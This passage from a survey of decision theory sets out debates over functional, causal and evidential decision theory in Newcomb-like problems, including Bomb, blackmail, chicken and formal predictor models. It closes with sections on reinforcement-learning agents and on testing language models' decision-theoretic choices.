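| Gene that causes smoking and cancer | Smoke | Don't smoke | Smoke |
| Termite letter | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging after tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presented FDT in a leading philosophy journal. The title refers to a man who must choose between Damascus and Aleppo when Death has already predicted where he will be. Yudkowsky and Soares give a version in which survival is worth $1 million and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. On one account of CDT, the man ends up 50.05% confident that he will stay, and at that point both cities look equally good to him. He calculates as though he had about an even chance of escaping, although he knows that Death will be wherever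 he goes. If someone offers him, for $1, a coin whose flip Death can't predict, he declines because it seems to give him no better odds than he already has. A follower of FDT would buy the coin. Without one, she would stay in Damascus, since fleeing would only waste $1,000.

In the 2017 conference version, Soares and Levinstein describe FDT as a generalization of Dai's theory, UDT, but the two theories differ in what they specify. In the later form of UDT, the agent clearly chooses a whole policy and judges it by its original probabilities, but there is little detail about how the policy affects the world. FDT has more detail about these effects, but under its published formula the agent chooses one output at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they would prefer to have the agent choose policies, and that the difference doesn't matter for the problems in their paper.

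### What a CDT agent would change about itself

A follower of CDT can see that she would often do better if she followed another theory. If she could rewrite her own decision procedure, she would make herself only partly updateless, because she would choose the changes for their effects, and they can't affect predictions that already exist.

Suppose an agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) can rewrite herself on Tuesday and will play Newcomb's game twice on Friday, with two different predictors who are each 99% accurate. One scanned her brain on Monday, and the other will scan it on Wednesday. If she programs herself to take one box from the Wednesday predictor, she raises her expected winnings in that game from $11,000 to $990,000. The contents of the Monday predictor's boxes are already fixed, so under CDT she gains $1,000 by programming herself to take both. The Monday predictor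 has probably predicted this, so she will probably win only $1,000 in that game and $1,000,000 in the other. An updateless agent would take one box in both games.

A follower of EDT would rewrite herself differently. Her choice of program on Tuesday is evidence about what the Monday scan showed, so she would program herself to take one box in both games. But she would not program herself to pay the mugger if she had already seen the coin land tails. Under each theory, the agent's new program keeps some of that theory's treatment of past events.

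The rewriting argument shows that causal decision theory (CDT) recommends its own partial replacement. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against CDT because they expect the correct theory of rational choice to endorse its own use. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept that a rational agent can be inconsistent over time. The argument also doesn't give someone who already faces a fixed prediction a reason to ignore CDT.

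### Bomb

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) presents a case in which following the best policy is fatal. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right costs $100. Left is free, but she can see that it holds a bomb, which will burn her to death if she takes it. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor left a note predicting that the agent would take Right. The predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. The agent is the last person in the universe, so her choice can't affect her reputation or any later prediction.

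The following table assumes that the predictor was asking what the agent would do if she saw a bomb in Left.

| Policy on seeing a bomb in Left | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong (1 in 10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | No bomb, so Left is free and safe | She sees the bomb, takes Left and dies |
| Take Right | She sees the bomb and pays $100 | No bomb, so Left is free and safe |

If she values her life at $10 million, a policy of taking Left has an expected cost of 10⁻¹⁷ dollars, while taking Right costs her almost exactly $100. Left is the better policy unless she values her life at more than 10²⁶ dollars. An updateless agent who has adopted that policy and then sees the bomb must be in the top right-hand cell of the table, where she will burn if she follows it.

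MacAskill thinks this violates the basic requirement that an agent who is certain of each option's outcome should choose the best option. CDT and EDT both satisfy this requirement here by recommending Right.

Abram Demski, who worked on these theories, replied in a comment on the essay that Left is the best choice by the probabilities that define the problem. The one-in-a-trillion-trillion error rate matters only if the predictor could have reached a different result, so Demski thinks a decision theorist should judge the agent across all the ways the story could have gone. MacAskill had objected to this standard with a simpler example, in which someone used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches but has since learned that she prefers hummus. Judged by her old beliefs, she should apparently still choose avocado. Demski answered that the policy "choose whichever you turn out to like" does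 better than "choose avocado" even by her old beliefs. This resolves the sandwich example but not the bomb problem, because there the best policy does conflict with what the agent has learned.

Dai's comment pointed out that the story leaves unclear what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left. A bomb in Left would then mean that the predictor had made a mistake, whatever the agent does on seeing the bomb, so UDT tells her to take Right. A later version of the case rules out this reading by stipulating that the prediction is about what she does when she sees the bomb.

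Because the predictor simulates her, she also has a reason to wonder whether she is the real agent or the simulated one. If she is the simulated one, taking Left saves the real agent $100, but that is a reason to burn only if she cares about the real agent as she does about herself. She would also lose this reason if the predictor used a method other than simulation, though the problem would otherwise be the same.

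*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) answers MacAskill point by point. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues that critics overlook the subjunctive dependence between the agent and the predictor. But a critic can accept that dependence and still deny that it matters to an agent who can see the bomb. The expected-value calculation shows that taking Left is an excellent policy to have adopted. It follows that the agent should now take Left only if the best policy also determines what is rational in each branch. Gauthier needed the same step from a rational disposition to a rational act, and even under his rule the agent could take Right, since she would be better off here without the disposition.

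### Schwarz's objections

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed a version of the FDT paper for a journal and later published his objections. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers a man who could avoid ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. Under FDT, he should not pay, because blackmailers tend to leave people alone if they predict a refusal. Schwarz calls this advice insane, since the man is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

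Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar case in which a blackmailer demands $1,000 and the victim loses $1 million if he refuses. She sends the letter only if she predicts that he will pay. Suppose she wrongly predicts payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for paying, so a follower of FDT refuses even after receiving the letter. At an error rate of 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 on average and he pays, although his payoffs after receiving the letter are the same at both rates.

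Schwarz also questions the claim that followers of FDT do better. Among people who have received a threat, those who pay do better than those who refuse. Refusers do better only if the comparison includes the threats they never receive. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent should count those threats, but says that the best design then depends on the environment, since someone might punish followers of FDT. An engineer could also change what the agent wants instead of its decision theory. A proud agent who would rather ruin both parties than submit will refuse blackmail under CDT. This is a good practical alternative where others can recognize pride, but it doesn't tell an agent without pride what to do.

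In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably never have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends that he have children. He ends up much worse off than a follower of CDT, who takes his own existence as settled.

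A more technical objection is that FDT requires the agent to suppose something impossible. If her decision procedure returns "one box", that is a mathematical fact, so it could not have returned anything else. In ordinary logic, everything follows from an impossible statement, so from "FDT recommends two boxes" she could derive both that the second box is empty and that it is full. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning, but point out that mathematicians reason sensibly about the consequences of unproved conjectures, some of which must be false. Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who chooses a given act, which is an ordinary possibility. This would remove the difficulty in many cases, including counterfactual mugging, so the objection is stronger against FDT's formula than against choosing policies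 in general.

### A theory of commitment

One response to this deadlock is to treat the two sides as compatible. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied (2026) asks the reader to make a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to doing. Decision theory would still be used to judge which acts are rational, while a separate commitment theory would be used to work out which situations the great commitment covers and when an agent should make her later self act irrationally.

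A follower of CDT could accept this proposal. In the desert, she would say that paying the driver is irrational but that she committed to it and is the sort of person who follows through. In Schmied's retelling of Bomb, the agent reaches for the safe box, finds that he can't betray his past self, and burns. Schmied grants that whether anyone could keep such a commitment is an empirical question.

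MacAskill had proposed something similar called global CDT, which judges acts, characters and rules separately by their effects. On that view, defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma can be the right act even if the right character to have is a cooperative one. In a comment on Schmied's essay, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran also holds that CDT and FDT are both right, because CDT identifies the rational act and FDT the rational decision procedure. He compares this to the difference between judging individual acts by their consequences and judging moral rules by theirs.

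Both sides accept that binding oneself in advance can be worthwhile, and the separation builds on this. But the separation works less well for people who never made the commitment. Under FDT, even a person who has never heard of the theory should pay the mugger, while commitment theory implies only that she should commit herself from now on.

Predictions made before the commitment are also a problem. By CDT's standards, the commitment worth making on Tuesday doesn't cover predictions based on Monday's scan, so it isn't the full updateless policy. Schmied replies that this hardly matters for human beings, because nobody has modeled them accurately enough to distinguish people who will make the great commitment from people who will adopt FDT. That seems true today, but only because of the limits of existing predictors, and the theories still disagree about Newcomb's problem itself.

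Many defenders of updateless choice would also refuse to call their recommendations irrational. They want a single standard that an agent can always follow, and an agent who thinks her own commitments are irrational will be tempted to look for exceptions.

### How far back to go

Anyone who accepts updateless choice, under whatever name, must decide which earlier standpoint to use. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz shows why this matters with a game called Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same as in the original Newcomb's problem, but a demon has put the million in the opaque box only if she thinks the player would take two boxes in the original. Everyone should take both boxes in the Revenge game, but people who would take one in the original will usually find only $1,000.

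Suppose the predictors in both games are 99% accurate, and an agent sees that she is playing the original game. If she judges her policy from a point when she already knew which game she would play, she should take one box. If she judges it from an earlier point, when she might have met either predictor, she must consider both games.

| Policy in the original game | Average if she meets the original predictor | Average if she meets the Revenge demon |
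|---|---|---|
| One box | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Two boxes | $11,000 | $991,000 |

One-boxing is then better only if the original game was at least slightly more likely than the Revenge game. If both were equally likely, she should take two boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares would exclude the Revenge game as unfair because its payoff depends on what she would do in a different problem, although they admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. An engineer would care more about how common each game is. One of Schwarz's readers argued that people often reward others for being trustworthy and rarely punish them for it, which is a plausible reason to prefer one-boxing in practice. But an agent who chooses as if she had no experience of the world can't use this reason, because it depends on that experience.

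A more recent standpoint avoids this difficulty but gives up some of the benefits. If the agent chooses the policy that would have looked best this morning, she will refuse to pay a mugger who tossed the coin yesterday and told her the result. She would choose the policy most defenders want if she reasoned from a point before the coin toss but after she learned how the world generally works. To do that, she has to know which facts count as background and which as the result of the toss, and the theory doesn't specify this. A central bank that adopts Woodford's timeless perspective also has to decide how far back to go.

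### What the earlier self knows

Evaluating a policy from an earlier standpoint leaves open how much mathematics the agent should know at that point. Suppose the mugger uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin, counting even as heads and odd as tails, and the digit is odd. To an agent who can't calculate the digit in advance, both results seem equally likely, so a policy of paying is worth $4,950. An agent who can calculate it from the start knows that heads is impossible, so the same policy is worth −$100. The first agent therefore pays and the second refuses, although both face the same demand and both now know the digit.

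Schmied discusses such a deterministic coin and considers it a reason to prefer full updatelessness. The agent would have to ignore the digit even after calculating it, but she can't ignore all of mathematics because she needs arithmetic to compare the policies. Dai acknowledged in 2009 that how to handle uncertainty about mathematics was an open problem.

Forgetting limits an agent's ability to commit its later selves. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, considers Sleeping Beauty, who may wake on both Monday and Tuesday but forgets Monday before Tuesday begins. She can commit herself on Sunday to a plan for both days, but on Monday she can't commit her Tuesday self to anything because she will forget the commitment.

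### What counts as the same procedure

Under FDT, an agent takes a prediction into account if it depends on her decision procedure. But a predictor can be accurate without relying on that procedure. MacAskill imagines that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and that a predictor knows only where the player comes from. Such a predictor isn't running anything like the player's procedure, so FDT apparently recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this, which removes much of the motivation for FDT. A defender can reply that taking both boxes is right in this case, because changing how the player decides wouldn't change her nationality, just as a worker's new resolution can't change the old school reports that a firm uses to predict her attendance.

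The reply requires distinguishing a model of the player from mere evidence about her, which MacAskill doubts anyone can do. A series of predictors could run from one that looks only at the player's nationality to one that simulates her in full, each slightly more detailed than the last. At some point in the series, FDT must switch from taking two boxes to taking one, although the predictors on either side of the switch are almost identical and may be equally accurate.

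MacAskill also argues that there may be no fact about which procedure a physical object is running. In his example, a foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly when a familiar one does not. It might be calculating the negative of each answer, or the same answers in a country where the minus sign means "positive". Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that FDT needs an account of when two algorithms are similar, and leave it to future work. Demski replied to MacAskill that other decision theories face related problems once an agent can reason about its own program.

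An evidential version of updateless choice avoids the question by counting every correlation between the policy and the world, but it may then have to count the correlation between choosing to smoke and having the smoker's gene. Armstrong suggests that agents who aren't identical can sometimes create the connection themselves. Each promises to decide as if their choices were linked, and if they all believe this, it becomes true. This requires agents who want to cooperate and can trust each other's promises, so it doesn't cover many of the conflicts that commitment theory began with.

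### When both sides commit

In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Ann goes straight | 5, 1 | −20, −20 |

If Ann can commit herself before Bob acts, and he can see it, she commits to going straight. He swerves and she gets 5. An updateless agent can achieve this without removing her steering wheel, by adopting the policy of going straight whatever Bob does. If Bob predicts this policy and chooses his best reply, he will swerve.

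But Bob can reason the same way. Suppose each driver is either stubborn and always goes straight, or flexible and swerves. Ann thinks Bob is flexible with probability g. Being stubborn is worth 5g − 20(1 − g) to her, and being flexible is worth 3g + (1 − g), so being stubborn is the better policy if g is above 21/23, about 0.91. If each driver thinks there is a 95% chance that the other is flexible, each expects 3.75 from being stubborn and 2.9 from being flexible, so both choose to be stubborn and they crash.

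Better information during the game doesn't solve the drivers' problem. A policy can include the instruction "swerve if the other driver is stubborn", but a driver known to have that policy encourages the other to be stubborn, so ignoring such information looks like an advantage when a driver chooses a policy beforehand. Adopting the policy earlier doesn't help either, because the other driver can adopt his just as early. Schelling's house buyer and seller had the same difficulty when each made a binding bet on a different price, but at least one of them could have bet first and told the other. When two agents each follow the policy they would have chosen at the outset, neither commits first.

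If the drivers are exact copies and know it, FDT gives a good answer. Both will make the same choice, so each compares a payoff of 3 for swerving with −20 for going straight, and both swerve. If the drivers merely resemble each other, the answer depends on how closely their decision procedures are linked, and FDT does not yet provide a way to measure that.

The same difficulty affects the claim that FDT protects its followers from blackmail. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, the blackmailer predicts the victim's policy and makes the threat only if the victim would pay, so the story assumes that the blackmailer adapts to the victim. A blackmailer who reasons like Ann could instead choose a policy of threatening everyone, including people who are certain to refuse, in the hope that victims who predict this will give in. If the victim has also chosen a policy of never paying, both suffer the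 million-dollar loss. Each policy would have been the best one against an opponent who adapts, and updateless choice doesn't determine which of them should adapt.

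## Formal models, feasible predictors and learning agents, 2014 to 2026

Several disputes about updateless choice depend on how the predictor works, which thought experiments usually don't specify. Since about 2014, researchers have described the predictor more exactly, as a player in a game, a variable in a causal model, or a procedure someone could carry out.

### A being that may still change the box

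In Weber's 2016 game, the being first fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, and the agent chooses without seeing which. She believes that, with some probability p, the being will then see her choice and be able to change the contents. The being has announced that the box will hold the large prize if and only if she takes that box alone, and its only aim is to make this true.

Let r be the small prize, R the large one, and x whatever the being put in the box at the start. Taking only the opaque box is worth

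pR + (1 − p)x,

and taking both is worth

r + (1 − p)x.

The x terms cancel, so she takes one box if p is at least r/R, which is 0.1% with the usual thousand and million. The being knows p and can do the same calculation, so its prediction is always right. It fills the box at the start if the agent will take one box and leaves it empty if she will take both. An agent who puts p at 0.2% gets the million, and one who puts it at 0.05% gets the thousand.

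Weber's p is therefore the probability that the agent's choice affects the box, whereas Lewis's figure is the predictor's accuracy. Suppose a predictor responds to the agent's choice with probability p and otherwise tosses a coin. Its forecast is right with probability p + (1 − p)/2, or (1 + p)/2. When p is 0.001, this equals 0.5005, the threshold from Lewis's formula. Weber's condition is consistent with CDT because it concerns a causal effect. In Nozick's version, the contents of the box are fixed before the agent chooses, so p is zero, and Weber's agent would take both boxes even if the being had never made a mistake.

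Weber calls the agent's beliefs the "secret ingredient" that resolves the paradox, because they let her doubt one of its conditions. She needs very little doubt, though, and some people who took one box in experiments may have thought there was at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that their choice could still matter. The agent gains here because the being can't commit itself to the contents of the box, whereas Schelling's house buyer gained by committing himself.

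Attitudes to risk complicate the result. Suppose the agent's utility is the square root of her winnings. If she thinks the box starts out empty, she takes one box only if p is at least 3.2%, but if she thinks it starts out full, about 0.05% is enough. At p = 1%, the being's prediction therefore comes true whichever choice it expects. If it expects one-boxing, it fills the box and she takes only that box, and if it expects two-boxing, it leaves the box empty and she takes both. Weber counts only the one-boxing outcome as an equilibrium, but the other seems to meet the same conditions. An agent who enjoys risk can be unpredictable, because for some values of p she would take both boxes if she thought the opaque one was full and only the opaque one if she thought it was empty.

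### Treating earlier players as followers

When Weber's agent chooses, she takes the being's first move as given, as players do in any Nash equilibrium. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) dropped this assumption. Its players believe that if they had chosen differently, everyone who moved before them would have foreseen it and acted differently. Each player treats the earlier players as followers who respond to her choice, although no causal influence runs backwards in time.

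In one of their examples, Peter decides whether to trust Mary. If he doesn't, both get 0. If he does, Mary can cooperate, which gives each of them 1, or cheat, which gives her 2 and him −1. By backward induction, Mary would cheat, so Peter doesn't trust her. But players of the new kind reason that if Mary were going to cheat, Peter would have foreseen it and she would not be facing the choice. Cheating therefore can't be an outcome that both of them foresee, so Peter trusts Mary, she cooperates, and each gets 1. The exchange in Parfit's desert is the same, and a rational traveler of this kind would pay the driver.

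Fourny and colleagues proved that every game they consider has exactly one such equilibrium, and that no other outcome is better for both players. These properties are attractive, given how many equilibria the theory of reputation allows. But they depend on everybody knowing that everybody reasons this way. If Mary reasons in the usual way and Peter trusts her anyway, she takes 2. Fourny and colleagues treat both ways of reasoning as rational, but based on different assumptions about what would have happened. That describes the dispute fairly, but it leaves open which assumption Mary should make once she sees that Peter has trusted her. The theory also covers only games in which people move one at a time and see all the earlier moves, so it doesn't apply to two drivers who commit simultaneously.

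### Conditioning on an act or on a policy

Decision theorists had mostly compared CDT and EDT on single choices. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* compares them for an agent that acts repeatedly in a world with some hidden fact, such as the contents of a box or whether the agent has a disease. At each step, a CDT agent estimates the probability of that fact using only its past actions and observations. An EDT agent also counts as evidence either the action it is about to take or its whole plan from then on, including what it would do in situations that may never arise. CDT has only one sequential version because a CDT agent treats neither its next action nor its later ones as evidence.

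The two versions of EDT lead to different choices in an imaginary world where half of all people carry a parasite that makes them ill and fond of cats. Illness has a value of −10, and seeing a doctor, who can prevent it, has a value of −4. An agent who doesn't see the doctor may meet a kitten, and petting it is worth 1. Since carriers usually pet kittens and healthy people usually don't, an agent following either version would leave the kitten alone. If she counts only her next act as evidence, she values skipping the doctor at −4.3, so she goes. If she counts her whole plan, her intention to leave any kitten alone already suggests that she is healthy, so she values skipping the doctor at −3.5 and doesn't go.

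Her plan does nothing to cure her, so this is the same kind of mistake as giving up smoking to avoid having a gene. Judging whole policies is therefore not enough to avoid such mistakes. A theory must also specify which connections between the policy and the world should count, and functional decision theory tries to do that with its account of dependence between procedures.

An agent who counts her whole policy as evidence also still updates on what she sees, so she isn't updateless. In another example, she may look into the opaque box before choosing. The predictor is 99% accurate, and the box is as likely to be full as empty before she considers her own choice.

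| Plan | EDT, counting the next act | EDT, counting the whole policy | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, then take both | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

An agent who considers her whole policy rates the plan of looking and then taking one box as highly as any other. But she wouldn't follow it, because once she saw a full box she would take both. The paper accepts only plans that the agent will carry out, so followers of either version of EDT avoid looking. A follower of CDT is indifferent between looking and not looking.

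The figures for CDT depend on the even chance that the box is full. In a related example, before the prediction is made, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines her $2,000 if she takes both boxes. An agent who follows CDT signs, because she values signing at $700,000 and refusing at $501,000. If she also took into account that she would take both boxes without the contract, she would value refusing at only $11,000.

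### Changing the agent's decision theory

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, asks which decision theory a policymaker should promote if schools or regulations could get everyone to follow the same one. Greene had proposed a similar test, which varies the theory an agent follows and allows the prediction to change as a result. Sjölander's model shows when the prediction will change.

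The model represents each person's decision theory as a variable, D, alongside her beliefs and other traits such as age and education. Her theory and beliefs help determine her act, A, which is 1 if she takes both boxes and 0 if she takes one. The prediction, Y, is 1 if the predictor expects both boxes and 0 if it expects one. It can depend on her traits and also on D. She receives

U = rA + R(1 − Y).

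The policymaker sets D for everyone, much as a medical researcher assigns a treatment. Under CDT everyone takes both boxes, and under EDT everyone takes one if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-box prediction when the policymaker switches people from EDT to CDT. The switch gains each person r and costs her RΔ on average, so CDT does better if

Δ < r/R.

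Suppose a predictor is right 99% of the time about people as they are now. If it works from school records that predate any lessons in decision theory, Δ is 0, and people taught CDT leave with $1,000 more on average than people taught EDT. But if it scans their brains after the lessons and is just as accurate, Δ is 0.98, and EDT yields $990,000 on average while CDT yields $11,000. The predictor's record is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the record alone which theory would make people richer.

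Lewis's accuracy threshold, Weber's condition and Sjölander's condition all compare a gap in the predictions with r/R, but they measure different gaps. The table applies them to predictors that are each right 99% of the time. In the last row, with probability 0.98 the predictor sees the choice and can still refill the box; otherwise a coin toss determines the contents.

| How the predictor works | Gap between people who take two boxes and people who take one | Effect of the act on the contents | Effect of the decision theory on the contents |
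|---|---|---|---|
| Old school records | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Brain scan shortly before the choice | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Usually able to refill the box | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

EDT followers use the first column of figures, CDT followers use the second, and Sjölander's policymaker uses the third. With the usual payoffs, any figure above 0.001 favors taking only one box.

The policymaker's measure rests on some strong assumptions. The policymaker sets one theory for a whole population, and Sjölander's results assume that everyone has accurate beliefs about whatever the theory requires them to estimate. The model also assumes that people act independently, which matters if the predictor learns from population statistics. One person who adopts CDT may have no effect on the forecast about her, but if a whole country adopts it, the predictor will soon learn to expect everyone to take both boxes.

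The measure compares theories that someone might teach and shows what has to change for people to become richer. It does not compare the acts still available once the box is closed, so it does not settle what a person should do at that point either.

Sjölander also proposes a "personal decision theory", under which people maximize their own expected payoff instead of the population average. If smoking benefits 60% of people and harms the rest, only the 60% should smoke under this theory, while everyone should smoke under CDT as Sjölander defines it. Many causal decision theorists would say that CDT already concerns the individual's own prospects. Both theories recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

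### A game with an ordinary predictor

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) describes how someone with enough money and few scruples could stage Newcomb's problem, although Ahmed once wrote that no real person would ever face it. The predictor sorts people into categories by traits such as education, height and brain volume, then predicts each person's choice from the past choices of people in the same category.

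Suppose 80% of the population is in a category where only 5% take one box, and the other 20% is in a category where 55% do. A predictor that always expects the more common choice in each category will be right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. It can equalize these rates at 77% by expecting one box from everyone in the smaller category and from a random 14% of the larger. At that accuracy, EDT values taking one box at $770,000 and taking both at $231,000, so EDT and CDT disagree.

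Collecting the data would take some deceit, because people's answers to hypothetical questions may not match what they do with real money. The organizers would tell one group of participants that the predictor had a certain accuracy, perhaps with paid witnesses to support the claim, and record their choices. If predictions based on those choices couldn't reach the claimed accuracy, the organizers would claim a lower one to a new group. Eventually the claim should become true, and later participants would have real evidence for it.

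The more difficult condition is that each participant must believe the predictor's accuracy applies to her, whatever she knows about herself. If she knows her category and how the predictor treats it, she learns nothing more about the box from her choice, and EDT also recommends taking both. The organizers therefore have to conceal the categories or choose ones that people can't identify in themselves. A participant might still think she is unusual, perhaps because she has thought of a clever argument. Neal calculates that the condition can hold exactly if she has no information that distinguishes one category from another, and can hold approximately in many other cases. He admits that whether a real game would satisfy it is an empirical question.

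Neal recommends taking both boxes in this game. To support this, he describes an impersonal version, in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone. It fills every opaque box if most people in the population would take one box, and otherwise leaves them all empty. Participants know that the majority is 80% but not which choice it makes. Someone who starts with no view on this and considers herself typical will think that her own choice matches the majority's with probability 0.8. Under EDT, one box is then worth $800,000 and both are worth $201,000. But everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so in any population the two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers, and one-boxers can't defend their choice by saying that it makes them richer than the two-boxers in the same game.

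Neal thinks the same reasoning applies when predictions depend on categories. If a participant knew exactly what linked her choice to the forecast, such as a family background she shared with earlier participants, she should take both boxes. This is true of every possible link, so he concludes that she should take both even without knowing which one exists. Ahmed rejected this step in an earlier argument of the same form. Her choice is evidence about the box only until she learns the link, so he sees nothing wrong with choosing differently before and after. A committed follower of EDT can therefore resist Neal's conclusion, although she can't use the argument from riches in the impersonal game.

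Neal's staged game also lacks the time inconsistency of the usual Newcomb problem. Its predictor, the easiest kind to build, relies on what other people in a participant's category did, so she can't improve the forecast by binding herself the day before unless doing so moves her into a different category. CDT therefore recommends taking both boxes at every stage.

Neal argues that near-perfect accuracy would require a detailed simulation of the participant's thoughts, which is beyond present technology. If the simulated person is conscious and has the same experiences, the participant can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation whose choice determines what is in the box. Neal argues that CDT then recommends taking one box. For example, if she gives each possibility even odds and cares only about the real person's winnings, taking one box gains her 500,000 on average and costs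 her 500. If the predictor runs several unreliable simulations, she may do best to choose at random.

Neal also concludes that nobody could run Newcomb insurance, in which the player bets on the prediction after choosing her boxes, without such a simulation. The game's payoffs suggest one difficulty. CDT recommends taking whichever number of boxes the player thinks the predictor expected, so a slight early leaning towards either choice can reinforce itself. A predictor that knows only her category would have to foresee which way she happens to lean. Neal finds that even with a simulation, CDT's advice may be unstable, but that there are reasonable ways to reach a sensible decision.

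### Agents that learn from rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it for what it does. Many such programs estimate the average reward from each act and come to favor the act with the highest estimate. In 2021, Bell and co-authors studied what happens when the rewards depend on the program's policy as well as its acts. Aryal and colleagues summarize the result as showing that such programs can settle only on ratifiable policies and may never find the best policy. A policy is ratifiable if the program would have no reason to change it, given how the world responds to that policy.

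Suppose the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque one holds $10 or nothing. A program takes only the opaque box 90% of the time. A perfect predictor reads this probability and fills the opaque box in 90% of rounds, independently of what the program does in that round. The program earns an average of $9 when it takes one box and $10 when it takes both, so it learns to take both more often, and the predictor fills the box less often. Eventually the program takes both every time and earns $1. If the predictor instead foresaw the program's actual choice in each round, the averages would be $10 for one box and $1 for both, and the program would learn to take one.

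Aryal and colleagues used the same payoffs to test an agent based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of choice in which an agent that can't assign probabilities prepares for the worst case. Their predictor reads the agent's policy and predicts its choice with an accuracy that ranges from 50% to 100%. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took both boxes when the accuracy was below 55% and one box when it was above.

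The general threshold gives this same switching point, since (1 + 1/10)/2 = 0.55. At that accuracy, taking one box earns 0.55 × $10 = $5.50, taking both earns $1 + 0.45 × $10 = $5.50, and any random mixture of the two earns the same amount.

The agreement shows that the program works as intended, but not that an agent can discover one-boxing through experience. The researchers gave the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. It also faced no uncertainty that called for worst-case reasoning. It calculated each policy's expected reward and chose the highest, and any program that ranked policies this way would have switched at the same point. Bell and co-authors' programs had the harder task of learning from their own rewards that a predictor was responding to their policy.

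### Language models

In late 2024, Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues published *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*, which includes questions with an agreed answer and questions on which decision theorists disagree. Answers to the disputed questions varied considerably between language models, and models that did better on the agreed questions tended to give answers more favorable to EDT. Newer models have since replaced the ones in that study. The results also concern stated opinions, which may not match what a model would do, because a model trained on the philosophical literature may repeat an argument without acting on it.

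Behavior in Newcomb's problem would be easier to test with a language model than with a person, because the experimenter can run a copy of the model. The copy receives the same prompt first, and its choice determines whether the opaque box is full. If the model and the copy use the same random numbers, the prediction can be perfect. If their choices are sampled independently, a model that takes one box 90% of the time will find the box full in 90% of games, and the copy's choice will match the model's in 82% of all games.

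With the usual sums, that model earns an average of $900,100, while a model that takes one box only 10% of the time earns $100,900. Yet in any single game, taking both boxes still earns $1,000 more than taking one. If developers rewarded the model for its winnings in each game, they might train it to take both boxes, for the same reason that Bell and co-authors' programs could miss the best policy. An experimenter could also ask the model what it would do, compare its answer with its actual choices, and test whether the model would pay to bind itself before the copy runs.
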